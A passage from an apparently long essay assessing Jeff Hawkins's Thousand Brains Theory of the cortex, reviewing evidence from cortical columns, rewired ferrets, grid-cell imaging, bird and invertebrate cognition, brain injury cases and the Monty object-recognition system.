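| Columns of cells that prefer edges at the same angle | Rats and squirrels | Their cells are still highly selective for edge angle |
| Barrels, clusters of cells that each serve mainly one whisker | Raccoons, beavers and cats | An animal can use whiskers without barrels |
| Bands of cells that prefer the same eye | About 30 per cent of squirrel monkeys examined | Primates with and without the bands have similar vision |

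Squirrel monkeys are especially useful here because some have ocular dominance columns and others don't. In *Monocular Cells Without Ocular Dominance Columns*, Adams and Horton (2006) recorded from nine squirrel monkeys to look for anything the columns might contribute to vision. As the title indicates, some cells respond to only one eye even in animals without the columns.

Haueis and Margulies conclude that the column has failed as a candidate for the cortex's basic building block, though some areas contain columns. Another possible candidate is the "canonical microcircuit", a repeated pattern of connections between types of neuron that has no fixed borders. It isn't yet clear whether all mammals share that pattern, and Horton and Adams doubt that a common building block exists.

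Outside neuroscientists seem to have rarely assessed the whole Thousand Brains Theory in detail, and most of the published argument concerns parts of it. Numenta replied to Horton and Adams in notes reproduced in a forum thread called *The Cortical Column*, defending its earlier theory of how the cortex learns sequences. It accepted that larger columns vary and suggested that they probably emerge through learning. Only minicolumns matter to that theory, and the cells in each one need only share their input and inhibit each other. The theory also needs the dense connections between columns that Horton and Adams count as evidence against columns.

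That reply doesn't fully defend the newer theory, which relies on the larger columns. The theory probably doesn't need sharp borders, since overlapping patches of cortex might each contain the necessary cells. But it does need small patches that can learn whole objects by themselves, and the evidence about borders and species doesn't show whether such patches exist.

### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

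If the whole cortex uses one learning algorithm, an area that normally handles one sense should be able to learn from another. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT tested this in ferrets, whose brains are very immature at birth, by removing the usual input to the auditory part of the thalamus in newborns. Fibres from the eyes then grew into that part of the thalamus, which passed their signals on to the auditory cortex.

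Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, examined the animals later. In a normal ferret's visual cortex, neighbouring cells prefer edges at similar angles, and the preferred angles are arranged like the spokes of a wheel around points called pinwheel centres. The team mapped these centres in three normal and four rewired animals. They also injected a tracer, in some cases straight after mapping the same animal, to see which cells were connected to one spot.

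| Measurement | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for one edge angle | Sharp | Equally sharp | No visual response |
| Pinwheel centres per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | None |
| Patches of cells connected to one spot | 12 | 12 | 4 |

Visual input had therefore changed both how the cells responded and how they connected to each other. But the original tissue still had some influence. The map was less orderly than in visual cortex, the patches of connected cells were larger, and Sur told MIT News that there was "less graceful organization" in the rewired area.

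The laboratory also tested whether ferrets could use this cortex to see, in an experiment described in *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023). The researchers rewired one side of the brain and trained the animals to respond differently to light and sound. The ferrets still recognised light as light after the researchers destroyed the normal visual part of the thalamus on that side. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets' ability to detect light fell sharply, but their hearing was largely unaffected.

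Makin and Krakauer accept that the auditory cortex was helping the animals see, but doubt that it had acquired a new function. The animals only had to notice a light, which doesn't require a map of edge angles. The auditory and visual areas also have similar circuits to begin with, so both might perform the same basic operations on any input, as Sur's team had suggested. Nobody knows whether the experiment would have worked in the prefrontal cortex, which has a different structure.

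Similar operations in two sensory areas would support Hawkins's theory, but the ferret experiments don't show what those operations are. Many learning methods, including gradient descent in ordinary convolutional networks, produce edge detectors from natural images. The experiments also didn't test whether the rewired cortex could learn an object or track a location on it.

Blind people provide a more natural case, because their visual cortex often becomes active when they read Braille. In one experiment, magnetic pulses applied to the back of the head doubled their reading errors. Makin and Krakauer warn that the pulses may also affect other areas and may disrupt the understanding of words rather than the sense of touch. They add that most of the unusual activity occurs in higher visual areas, some of which may respond to touch in sighted people too. Blindness may therefore strengthen connections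 that everyone has rather than give the cortex a new function.

### Grid-like signals in human imaging

The theory also requires the cortex to represent locations, perhaps with cells like the grid cells of the entorhinal cortex. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen across small blocks of brain tissue, each containing a huge number of neurons, so it can't detect single cells. Christian Doeller, Caswell Barry and Neil Burgess found a way around this limit in 2010, when they scanned people moving through a virtual arena.

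Their method depends on the triangular pattern of grid cells. The pattern has three main axes, so it looks the same after a turn of 60 degrees. If many cells share the same axes, their combined activity should differ between movement along the axes and movement between them. The signal would then rise and fall six times over a full circle of directions:

signal = average + strength × cos(6 × (θ − φ))

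Here θ is the direction of movement and φ is the orientation of the grid. Researchers estimate φ from part of the data and check whether it predicts the signal in the rest. Doeller and colleagues found the sixfold pattern in the entorhinal cortex and in parts of the frontal, parietal and temporal cortex.

In 2016, Alexandra Constantinescu, Jill O'Reilly and Timothy Behrens found a similar pattern in people who weren't navigating. Participants watched a drawing of a bird whose neck and legs changed length. The two lengths were the axes of an imaginary map, so a change in the bird's shape was a movement in some direction across it. The signal rose and fell six times over a full circle of directions in the entorhinal cortex, the medial prefrontal cortex and several other areas. This is probably the best evidence for Hawkins's idea that people use spatial machinery for abstract subjects.

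The grid-like signal in these scans is still far from evidence that every column has a reference frame. A block of tissue 3 millimetres wide covers about 36 columns half a millimetre across, and the scan gives one number for all of them. The signal may also partly reflect input from the entorhinal cortex rather than a grid within the area itself. Most of the areas that show it are far from the first stages of vision and touch, where the theory's claim is most unusual. The tasks also involved a person's place in an arena or a position on a map of bird shapes, not a fingertip's position on a mug.

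Imaging couldn't easily disprove the theory either. If each column had a grid with its own orientation, the high points of one would often coincide with the low points of another. With 36 randomly oriented grids of equal strength, the average signal would typically be only about a sixth as strong as the signal from one. A scan could therefore show no grid signal even if every column had a grid.

Recordings from individual cells avoid this problem. In 2013, Joshua Jacobs and colleagues reported grid-like cells in the entorhinal and cingulate cortex of epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment*, a 2024 review, also lists grid-like responses in the human cingulate and prefrontal cortex. None of these findings concerns the primary sensory areas.

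### Grid cells in the rat's touch area

One team has reported grid cells in a primary sensory area (Long and Zhang, 2021, *A novel somatosensory spatial navigation system outside the hippocampal formation*). They put electrodes into the primary touch cortex of eight rats and recorded 2,025 probable neurons while the rats searched a box for food. Most of the recordings came from layers 4 to 6, which include the layer where Hawkins expects to find location cells.

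The researchers scored how closely each cell's activity matched a triangular grid, and set a threshold that only 1 per cent of scores from shuffled data passed. Seventy-two cells, or 3.6 per cent, passed it, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Another 195 cells passed a separate test for place cells, which fire mainly in one or a few parts of the box. When the researchers trimmed the whiskers of two more rats, they still classed 17 of 461 cells as grid cells, so the pattern didn't seem to depend on whisker contact.

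Long and Zhang note that computational work had predicted grid-like cells throughout the neocortex, and their result fits that prediction. It fits the details of the Thousand Brains Theory less well. The cells tracked where the rat was in the box, while the theory needs cells that track where a paw or whisker is on an object. The firing points were on average 43 centimetres apart, too far apart to distinguish places on a mug-sized object. When the researchers moved a visual marker by 90 degrees, the firing areas of four place cells moved with it. The touch cortex may therefore have been receiving the brain's ordinary map of the surroundings.

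*Are Grid-Like Representations a Component of All Perception and Cognition?*, a 2022 review, calls Long and Zhang's result preliminary, along with related findings from rat visual cortex by a team with the same lead author. It points out that the experiments didn't rule out that the cells were responding to what the rats saw or touched, and recommends recording the same cells while changing those stimuli. The 2024 review of social and spatial representations states that nobody has recorded grid cells outside the entorhinal cortex in rodents, which contradicts Long and Zhang's report. No independent laboratory seems to have published a replication.

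### Movement signals in sensory areas

There is better evidence that sensory areas help to control movement. Cells in layer 5 of the primary visual cortex send signals to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes and head. In 2010, Carl Petersen's laboratory showed that stimulating the whisker area of a mouse's touch cortex makes the whiskers pull back, through a route that doesn't depend on the motor cortex.

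Hawkins's theory also requires information to travel in the other direction, because a column needs a signal about a movement to update its location. Some visual cells do seem to get this signal. In 1992, Michael Goldberg's laboratory found cells in the parietal cortex of monkeys that began to respond to a spot of light just before an eye movement brought the spot into their part of the visual field. The cells could do this only if they had information about the coming movement.

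Later recordings in monkeys found such cells often in one of the higher visual areas but hardly ever in the primary visual cortex. This fits poorly with the theory, in which even the first areas update locations with each movement, although the recordings measured changes in what a cell responds to, not a location signal in layer 6. Walking and running strongly affect activity in the visual cortex of mice, but the effects of body movement in monkeys seem much smaller.

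The theory also requires more than a signal that an animal is running. To update a position on a mug, a column needs the direction and distance of the finger's movement relative to the mug. Rival theories that combine perception with action also predict movement signals in sensory areas, so these signals give Hawkins's version little extra support.

### Whole objects and voting

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether one column can learn a complete object, or whether columns vote on what they are sensing. Hawkins's simulations show that both are possible in a model. People recognise objects with fewer touches when they use more fingers, which is consistent with voting, but any system that combines evidence from several fingers should show the same improvement.

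The closest physiological evidence concerns "border ownership". In 2000, Rüdiger von der Heydt's laboratory reported that many cells in the early visual cortex of monkeys respond more strongly to an edge when the object it belongs to is on a particular side. A cell might respond more to the left edge of one square than to the right edge of another, even when the image within the cell's small receptive field is identical. Its response must therefore depend on the larger shape, which suggests that the early visual areas do more than detect simple edges.

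But information about which side an object is on is much less than a model of the object. That information could come from a higher area that has already separated the object from its background, as a conventional hierarchy would allow. A better test would be Hawkins's further prediction that these cells keep responding to the same part of a familiar object as it rotates.

The ferret study traced the long-range connections in the upper layers, where the theory expects columns to exchange votes. In both normal visual cortex and rewired auditory cortex, these connections mainly linked places that responded best to edges at similar angles. That arrangement would help neighbouring columns agree about a contour. But voting about objects would need links between cells that represent the same object, even when one column senses a handle and another a rim. The tracing showed no sign of such links,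 though it doesn't rule them out, since cells that respond best to the same angle could also help to represent a whole object.

### Networks that resemble visual cortex before training

Research on artificial networks suggests that some brain-like activity comes from architecture alone. In *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (2025), Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner of Johns Hopkins University showed pictures to untrained networks with random weights. They tested how well the networks' activity predicted the responses of visual cortex in monkeys and people to the same pictures.

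Convolutional networks improved greatly when the researchers had them compute more features while reducing the spatial detail. The same changes helped other networks much less, including transformers, the type behind most language models. The researchers used brain recordings to fit a simple formula connecting each network's activity to the brain's, but the network's own weights stayed random.

*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reports a related result with a different method. The study measured how differently a network responded to each pair of pictures, did the same for the human brain, and compared the two sets of differences. An untrained convolutional network matched the primary visual cortex better than one trained with backpropagation did. However, the untrained network's correlation with the brain was only 0.053, where 1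 is a perfect match, so both networks were very poor models of that area.

Claims that training makes networks less like the brain need particular caution. The central finding of *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026) is not supported, according to a correction in August 2026. The paper had reported that one pass through the training data reduced the networks' resemblance to primary visual cortex by 25 to 90 per cent, depending on the learning rule.

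Even the Johns Hopkins result concerns how networks represent pictures, not how quickly they learn. In the 2026 comparison, the untrained network resembled visual cortex but identified only 10 per cent of test pictures correctly, no better than guessing among ten categories, while the trained one identified 75 per cent. A brain-like starting point might reduce the number of examples a network needs in training, but showing this would require training different architectures on the same small dataset and comparing how fast they improve.

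Convolutional networks, the architecture that did best, descend from a 1980 design by Kunihiko Fukushima, who based it on Hubel and Wiesel's studies of the visual cortex. Their resemblance to the visual cortex supports the value of built-in structure, but it does not favour the structure Hawkins proposes, because they have no object-centred reference frames or voting columns.

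## Intelligence in brains without a neocortex or with part of it missing

Animals allow a more direct test of the brain-structure claim, because some of them solve hard problems without a neocortex. The result depends on how strictly someone states the claim:

- The neocortex version holds that general intelligence needs a neocortex.
- The circuit version holds that it needs some similar circuit, repeated many times, in whatever kind of tissue.
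- The function version holds that it needs only certain functions, such as remembering things that are out of sight and predicting the results of actions.

Hawkins's position lies between the last two, since he requires reference frames and voting but not every biological detail. The function version hardly concerns brains, because a machine of any design could satisfy it. No animal has general intelligence in the human sense, so studies of animals can test only parts of this version.

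### What crows and parrots can do

Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago. In mammals, much of the pallium, the outer part of the forebrain, forms the neocortex, which is a layered sheet of cells. In birds, most of the pallium looks like clusters of cells instead.

New Caledonian crows can nevertheless choose a tool for later use. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, six crows had to pick one of five objects to use on an apparatus they had seen earlier and would reach later. Four learned to choose correctly in 20 to 25 training trials. With new combinations of tool and apparatus, three of the four still chose correctly seven to nine times out of ten, compared with two out of ten expected from guessing. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, crows solved problems using several tools even though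 a wooden screen kept them from seeing all the parts at once.

Parrots have comparable abilities. Irene Pepperberg taught a grey parrot called Alex to name about 50 objects and to say whether two things had the same colour, shape or material. In 2020, Amalia Bastos and Alex Taylor reported that keas, large parrots from New Zealand, could use the proportions of tokens in two jars to judge which jar was more likely to yield a winning token.

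Birds don't always learn such things quickly. Alex's training lasted for decades. In *Recursive sequence generation in crows*, two crows learned to peck nested brackets in order, such as { }. One averaged 6 days per training sequence and the other averaged 10. They needed more trials than monkeys had, though the monkeys were probably familiar with that kind of task. In *Neurons in the Hippocampus of Crows Lack Responses to Non-spatial Abstract Categories*, two other crows matched numbers of dots correctly about 77 per cent of the time over 75 sessions of about 500 trials each.

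Crows don't seem to learn simple associations faster than chickens. In *Learning and motor inhibitory control in crows and domestic chickens*, crows took an average of 73 trials to learn which choice brought food, and chickens took 71. When the researchers reversed the rule, crows took 122 trials and chickens 87, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Crows were much better at reaching around a transparent cylinder instead of pecking straight at the food inside. They succeeded in 73 per cent of trials, compared with 23 per cent for chickens, though only four crows took this test.

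Skill at such problems also varies between close relatives. In *Did tool-use evolve with enhanced physical cognitive abilities?*, five of eight New Caledonian crows learned a task with canes, but none of seven carrion and hooded crows did. Eight of twelve woodpecker finches also learned it, about as quickly as the New Caledonian crows, despite their much smaller brains. Crows' main advantage may therefore be self-control and planning rather than learning associations from less data.

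### A cortex-like circuit in the bird forebrain

The circuit version would fit the evidence from birds if their brains contained wiring like that of the neocortex. Stacho, Herold and colleagues (2020), in *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain*, looked for such wiring in pigeons and barn owls. They passed polarised light through thin slices of pigeon brain to see the direction of nerve fibres, and used tracers in both species to see which cells connect.

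In the birds' areas for sight, hearing and touch, most fibres ran in two directions at right angles, as they do in the mammalian cortex. In a repeating circuit, cells that receive signals from the thalamus connect to the layers above them in column-like strips, and other cells carry signals sideways to neighbouring strips and to distant areas. The match with mammals isn't exact. For example, the birds' input cells receive much more feedback than the corresponding cells in layer 4 of the cortex.

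Stacho and colleagues think that birds and mammals probably inherited this circuit from their common ancestor, but they accept that it could have evolved twice. According to *Functional constraints in the evolution of brain circuits*, Harvey Karten had already described similar circuits in the two groups in the 1960s and proposed that they evolved from the same ancestral cells.

Newer studies of development point towards separate evolution. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) gave chick embryos a chemical that marks newly formed cells, on different days, to find out when each part of the circuit forms. They compared the results with mice and geckos.

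| Feature | Mouse neocortex | Main chick sensory circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Embryonic origin | Upper part of the pallium | Lower part, which in mammals mostly forms the amygdala and smell areas |
| Cells that receive signals from the thalamus | Form after some other cortical cells | Form first |
| Last cells to form | Join the circuit and combine its signals | Mostly stay outside the circuit |

The researchers also compared which genes were active in each cell. Inhibitory cells, which quieten other cells, were very similar in chicks and mice, but most excitatory cells, which carry the main signals through the circuit, were different. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025) reached much the same conclusion, except that excitatory cells in the hippocampal regions were similar across species. Marco Grillo,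 one of Rueda-Alaña's co-authors, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats, which look alike but develop differently (Stockholm University, *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms*, 2025).

This conclusion depends partly on how biologists define shared ancestry. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues assume that an inherited circuit keeps its developmental history, but some biologists treat cells as related if they use the same genes, wherever they formed. Zaremba and colleagues found that cells from two separate parts of the chicken pallium become more alike late in development, so a cell's origin doesn't fully determine what it becomes. They also found that some bird neurons resemble cells in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. The circuit as a whole now looks more likely to have evolved separately, but some of its parts were probably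 inherited from a common ancestor.

### What separate evolution implies

If the circuits evolved separately, the neocortex version is weaker. Crows would then be planning with circuits made of different excitatory cells, from a different part of the embryo, so planning wouldn't require the particular structure of the neocortex.

The circuit version may become stronger, because two lineages that independently arrive at similar wiring probably faced a similar problem. Wings in both birds and bats similarly suggest that wings are a good solution to flight. In simulations by Rueda-Alaña and colleagues, growing chick and mouse circuits produced similar activity despite developing on different schedules, which fits this explanation.

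However, the problem they faced may have been processing sensory signals rather than thinking. Geckos and pigeons have similar circuits but lack a crow's talent for tools, so the circuit can't be sufficient for such abilities. Crows may not even use it for planning. Stacho and colleagues found the cortex-like pattern only in sensory areas, and *Conscious birds* also states that it is confined to them. The nidopallium caudolaterale, or NCL, does much the same work in birds as the prefrontal cortex does in mammals, but it lies in a region where the fibres form an irregular patchwork.

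Bird and mammal brains look more alike in how whole regions connect. *The conscious crow* describes the bird pallium as a network of specialised modules around a few well-connected hubs, of which the NCL is the largest. Mammals have a similar network. Planning may therefore depend more on combining information from many areas than on repeating a column, which would favour the function version.

### Bees and octopuses

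Insects and octopuses are a harder test for the circuit version. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple nervous system.

A honeybee has about a million neurons. It can learn to link a smell with sugar after one pairing, and three pairings can leave a memory that lasts for days. In 2001, Martin Giurfa and colleagues showed bees a colour at the entrance to a maze and rewarded them for choosing the arm with the same colour. After about 60 training visits, the bees could also match black-and-white patterns, which they hadn't seen in training. Other bees learned to choose whichever pattern was different from the one at the entrance.

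Bees may be able to solve the matching task without an abstract idea of sameness. In 2018, Alex Cope and colleagues built a model of the bee brain in which some neurons respond more weakly to something the bee has just seen. The model could solve the task by using the strength of that response.

The common octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms. In 1992, Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto trained octopuses in about 20 trials to attack either a red ball or a white one. Other octopuses watched four attacks and then mostly chose the same ball without any training. Critics questioned whether the observers had learned by imitation or had simply become more interested in that ball.

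Bees and octopuses share a broad wiring pattern in the areas they use for learning. A small number of input fibres connect to a far larger number of tiny neurons, which connect to relatively few outputs. This gives similar experiences more distinct patterns of activity, so learning about one interferes less with memories of the other. The pattern has little in common with a cortical column, so it suggests that some kinds of wiring help with fast memory, but not that intelligence needs the wiring found in the cortex.

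Both animals fall far short of general intelligence. In these experiments they chose between a few sights or smells, usually for food, and nobody has shown that either can learn an open-ended range of skills as a person can. Bees have evolved to learn about flowers, so they probably start with a strong prior about which smells and colours matter. Their fast learning shows that a tiny brain can be sample-efficient at a narrow task.

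### People with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one side of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy. *Hemihydranencephaly* cites a study by Pulsifer and colleagues of 71 such children, whose average age at surgery was 7.2 years. Their cognitive abilities changed little but were not necessarily normal, because many children who need this operation already have intellectual disabilities from the epilepsy or whatever caused it. According to *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, children regain at least some movement and feeling after the operation and may recover language whichever side the surgeons operate on.

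Some people are born with only one cerebral hemisphere. *Hemihydranencephaly* reports that most of the known cases could learn in many areas, and concludes that one hemisphere and an intact brainstem are enough for higher cognition to develop. Such cases are rare, and doctors may be more likely to publish the surprising ones.

The brain can also adapt to smaller injuries early in life. In 2022, Elissa Newport and colleagues studied 15 young people who had lost the usual language areas on the left side to a stroke around the time of birth. They understood language about as well as their healthy siblings, using the mirror-image areas on the right. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* mentions a woman who grew up without a left temporal lobe and speaks both English and Russian. It adds that people with one hemisphere are worse than others at recognising words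 and faces.

Adults can sometimes adapt too. In *Case Report*, Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022) examined a high-functioning man six years after surgeons disconnected one of his hemispheres following a stroke. The networks in his remaining hemisphere were more closely connected to each other than in 20 healthy people. But adults who lose the left hemisphere usually lose most of their speech, though young children often regain theirs after the same loss.

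These cases show that the developing cortex is flexible, not that people can do without a cortex. One hemisphere still has around 8 billion cortical neurons, more than most estimates for an entire chimpanzee cortex, so even the neocortex version of the claim is compatible with these cases. The results also fit Hawkins's idea that columns can serve different functions, although the mirrored location of language suggests that some parts of the cortex suit language better than others.

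The cases don't rule out brain size as an explanation for fast learning either. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, a compute-optimal network cut to half its size would need about 2.5 times as much data. Some children hear about ten times as much speech as others, so a 2.5-fold increase in the data a child needs would be hard to notice.

### Hydrocephalus and the "missing" brain

More dramatic claims come from studies of hydrocephalus, in which fluid builds up inside the brain and presses it against the skull. *Long-term memory* repeats the best-known ones, which the British paediatrician John Lorber made and *Science* reported in 1980. Lorber studied about 600 people and said that fluid filled 95 per cent of the skull in 60 of them. Half of those 60 had above-average IQs. One was a mathematics student with an IQ of 126, whose brain Lorber thought might weigh only 50 or 150 grams.

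Lorber based this on the thickness of the tissue between the fluid and the surface of the brain, which he put at about a millimetre instead of the normal 4.5 centimetres. Most of those 4.5 centimetres are white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect neurons, while the cortex is only about 2.5 millimetres thick. Scanners in the 1970s also weren't good at measuring a layer as thin as a millimetre. A neurosurgeon in the same *Science* article warned that a skull can contain much more brain than a scan seems to show.

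A scan can make it look as if more cortex is missing than really is. *Life without a brain* (Ferris, Cai and colleagues, 2019) reports the chance discovery of severe hydrocephalus in a two-year-old rat. Its visual and auditory cortex had become a thin ribbon, and much of its brain was unrecognisable. But the volume of its whole cortex was only 7 per cent below that of other rats. The skull had probably expanded early in life, stretching the cortex over a larger area. The front of the cortex and the motor areas looked intact.

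The rat learned a maze and walked along a beam about as well as the others. But it huddled in a corner when the researchers gave it objects to explore, so its behaviour wasn't entirely normal.

Hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid replaces most or all of both hemispheres, also casts doubt on Lorber's guess about the student. Radoš, Klarica and colleagues (2014), in *Volumetric analysis of cerebrospinal fluid and brain parenchyma*, measured 80 cubic centimetres of tissue in the upper part of the brain of a 30-year-old woman with the condition, where it filled only 2 per cent of the space. That much tissue weighs about 80 grams, which is within Lorber's range for the student's brain. Yet Pavone, Praticò and colleagues (2014), in *Hydranencephaly*, describe the outlook for the condition as severe, and most people who have it never learn to speak. The student therefore probably had much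 more brain tissue than Lorber thought.

Mammals can do a great deal without a cortex. Ferris and colleagues cite experiments on several mammals that lost their cortex soon after birth. They could eat, play, mate and raise young, with fairly minor movement problems. But no known person has developed normal language and reasoning without a cortex. This shows that the human brain depends on the cortex for these abilities, though other intelligent systems may not need one.

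### New structure or more neurons

If human abilities came mainly from more neurons of the same kind, a researcher who understood a monkey's brain would already have most of the design, but if they came from a new kind of circuit, AI might have to reproduce that circuit. Many of the counts below come from a method Suzana Herculano-Houzel introduced in 2005, in which researchers dissolve brain tissue and count the cell nuclei. The last column gives the number of neurons in the cortex for mammals and in the pallium for birds.

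| Animal | Neurons in total | Neurons in cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 1 million | None |
| Common octopus | 500 million | None |
| Red junglefowl, the chicken's wild ancestor | 220 million | 60 million |
| Raven | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Rhesus monkey | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Chimpanzee, estimated | 28 billion | 6 billion |
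| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | Unknown | 37 billion |

The table helps to explain how birds with small heads can be so capable. Their neurons are small and tightly packed, so a macaw has more of them in its pallium than a rhesus monkey has in its much larger cortex. Ravens have about 20 times as many pallial neurons as junglefowl. If other crows and domestic chickens differ by a similar amount, having many more neurons helps with planning and self-control but hardly speeds up simple learning.

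The human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. A 2023 comparison by Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues found that people, chimpanzees and gorillas have nearly all the same types of cortical cell, although some genes are more active in people and others less. Both findings favour the view that human intelligence comes from having more neurons of the same kind.

But the number of neurons can't be the whole explanation, since pilot whales have more than twice as many cortical neurons as people. Human brains also mature more slowly than those of chimpanzees and have a much larger bundle of fibres connecting the main language areas. These are changes to an existing design, but they could still matter a great deal.

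Some of the human advantage may come from social learning. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half and 106 chimpanzees. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but much better on social tasks such as learning a solution by watching someone. This suggests that inborn social abilities give children access to what other people know. It doesn't show that extra neurons are unimportant, because a toddler's brain is still developing.

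The human brain seems more likely to have evolved through enlargement, with modest changes to wiring, timing and social abilities, than through the addition of an entirely new circuit. That would make it weaker evidence for a special human learning algorithm, but all mammals might still share a learning algorithm that AI lacks.

### What comparisons between species can't control

Species differ in more than their number of neurons. A crow has more neurons than a chicken, but also a different body, diet, social life and upbringing. Researchers can change the number of neurons in an artificial network while keeping everything else the same, but they can't give a chicken as many neurons as a crow without changing anything else.

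Tests may also suit one species better than another. Critics of Herrmann's study pointed out that the children, unlike the chimpanzees, were tested by their own species. Three chickens failed to finish the reversal task described above, and it's hard to tell whether they couldn't learn the new rule or lost interest. *Does trappability and self-selection influence cognitive performance?* describes an attempt to reduce such problems in 110 wild magpies. The researchers tried to test every bird in a group, not only the willing ones, and earlier work had found that several measures of motivation didn't affect the results. This works within a species, but researchers can't be sure that a crow and a monkey want their rewards equally.

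Trial counts leave out what an animal learned earlier, just as a learner driver's practice hours leave out what the driver already knew. Laboratory crows have often taken part in earlier experiments, and many studies include only a handful of birds. Evolution also provides a very small sample, because human-level intelligence is known to have appeared in only one lineage. Several of that lineage's features could have been essential, and comparisons with other animals can't show which ones.

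## Monty, the working system built on the theory

Researchers can change one feature of a program and leave the rest alone, which they can't do with a crow's brain. The Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit that grew out of Hawkins's company Numenta, has built a program called Monty to test its theory of the cortex. Leadholm and colleagues at the project released the first measurements of Monty's performance in July 2025. Monty had to recognise household objects in a simulation and work out their orientation.

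Monty consists of sensor modules, learning modules (its counterparts to cortical columns) and a motor system that moves the sensors. It doesn't simulate neurons. The Thousand Brains Project's *FAQ* assigns features, movement and whole objects to different layers of a real column, but Monty handles all three with ordinary three-dimensional geometry.

### How Monty learns an object

Monty's sensor is a simulated camera that records depth as well as colour. It sees only a small patch of the object at a time, 64 pixels on each side. From each patch, the sensor module works out where the centre point is in space, which way the surface faces there, how it curves and what colour it is. The learning module uses these measurements to build a model:

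1. For a new object, the module sets up an empty three-dimensional coordinate system, which is the object's reference frame.
2. The sensor scans the object in a spiral. After each movement, the module updates its location in the reference frame to match.
3. The module stores a point at that location, along with the surface's direction, curvature and colour. It skips points that are almost the same as ones it already has.
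4. The experimenters turn the object and repeat the scan. In most tests they showed each object from 14 angles, one for each face and corner of a cube.

The experimenters also supply the object's name and exact rotation for every scan, so the module can combine the views into one model, a cloud of points. Leadholm and colleagues describe storing a point as the simplest possible form of Hebbian learning, because it links a feature to the location active at the same moment.

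### How Monty recognises an object

A single patch of curved wall could come from many places on many objects, so the learning module begins with the stored points in all its models. For each point, it calculates how the object would have to be rotated for the stored surface to face the same way as the sensed one. Each hypothesis consists of an object, a rotation and a location on the object, with a score for the evidence in its favour. Because the module calculates rotations instead of choosing from a list, it can find rotations that were absent from its training.

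When the sensor moves, the module moves every hypothesis with it:

new location = old location + R⁻¹ × movement

R is the object's rotation according to that hypothesis, and R⁻¹ reverses it. Suppose one hypothesis is that a mug is lying on its side with its rim to the right. If the sensor moves 3 centimetres to the right in the room, the hypothesised location moves 3 centimetres towards the rim in the model of the mug.

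The module then compares what the sensor detects with the stored points near each new location. The evidence rises if the surface faces the expected way and falls if it doesn't. A matching colour also raises the evidence, but a wrong colour never lowers it, because the designers wanted shape to matter more. Recognition ends when one hypothesis leads all the others by a set margin, or after 500 steps.

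The next table works through a simplified case in which Monty has to tell a mug from a soup can of the same width. Each match adds 1 to the score and each mismatch subtracts 1, whereas Monty's real scores depend on how close the match is.

| What the sensor finds | Mug, handle on the right | Mug, handle on the left | Soup can |
|---|---|---|---|
| A curved wall at the front | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same wall, 3 centimetres higher | 2 | 2 | 2 |
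| A narrow, sharply curved surface out to the right | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| More of that surface, 2 centimetres lower | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The second movement, which takes the sensor to the handle, is a deliberate test. The module aligns its models of the mug and the can and finds the point on the mug that is farthest from the can. That point is on the handle, so the motor system sends the sensor there. If the sensor had found nothing, the evidence for a handle on the right would have fallen instead.

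In experiments with a finger-like sensor that follows surfaces, these deliberate tests raised accuracy from 95.6 to 96.4 per cent and cut the typical number of steps from 30 to 28. The improvement was small because the sensor already tended to follow rims and handles, which often identify an object. The simulated sensor can jump straight to the point it needs, but a robot's hand would have to find a path there.

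### How voting speeds up agreement

Voting uses the same formula but replaces the movement with the gap between two sensors. Suppose one sensor detects the front wall of the mug, and a second is 6 centimetres to its right and slightly further back. The first sensor's module still has hypotheses for both the mug and the can. For each hypothesis, it calculates where on the object the second sensor should be and sends that location as a vote.

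The second sensor should be pointing at empty space if the object is a can, or at the handle if it is a mug with its handle on the right. The second module detects a narrow curved surface, which could be the handle of a mug or a spoon, and the vote adds evidence for the mug. The two modules can agree before either sensor has moved. These votes contain more information than those in Hawkins's 2017 simulation, in which columns shared only the object's identity.

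Leadholm and colleagues tested voting with a grid of neighbouring visual patches, each connected to its own learning module. Adding modules greatly reduced the number of steps, while accuracy stayed about the same. But some of the extra speed may have come from the stopping rule, which required only two modules to reach a confident answer. A larger group is more likely to have two sensors that start on revealing parts of the object, even if their modules never exchange votes. The experiment doesn't seem to have included a group of modules without voting, which would have separated the effect of voting from that of the stopping rule.

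Most of the other tests use a single module. In a forum discussion of the earlier paper by Clay and colleagues, the team said that perception with only one sensor module is "very slow and laborious", like seeing the world through a straw. The team started with one to make sure it worked properly.

### Tests on 77 household objects

The objects came from the YCB set, a standard collection in robotics that includes food packets, fruit, tools and kitchenware. Random guessing among the 77 objects would be right 1.3 per cent of the time.

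| Test | Objects recognised | Median error in rotation |
|---|---|---|
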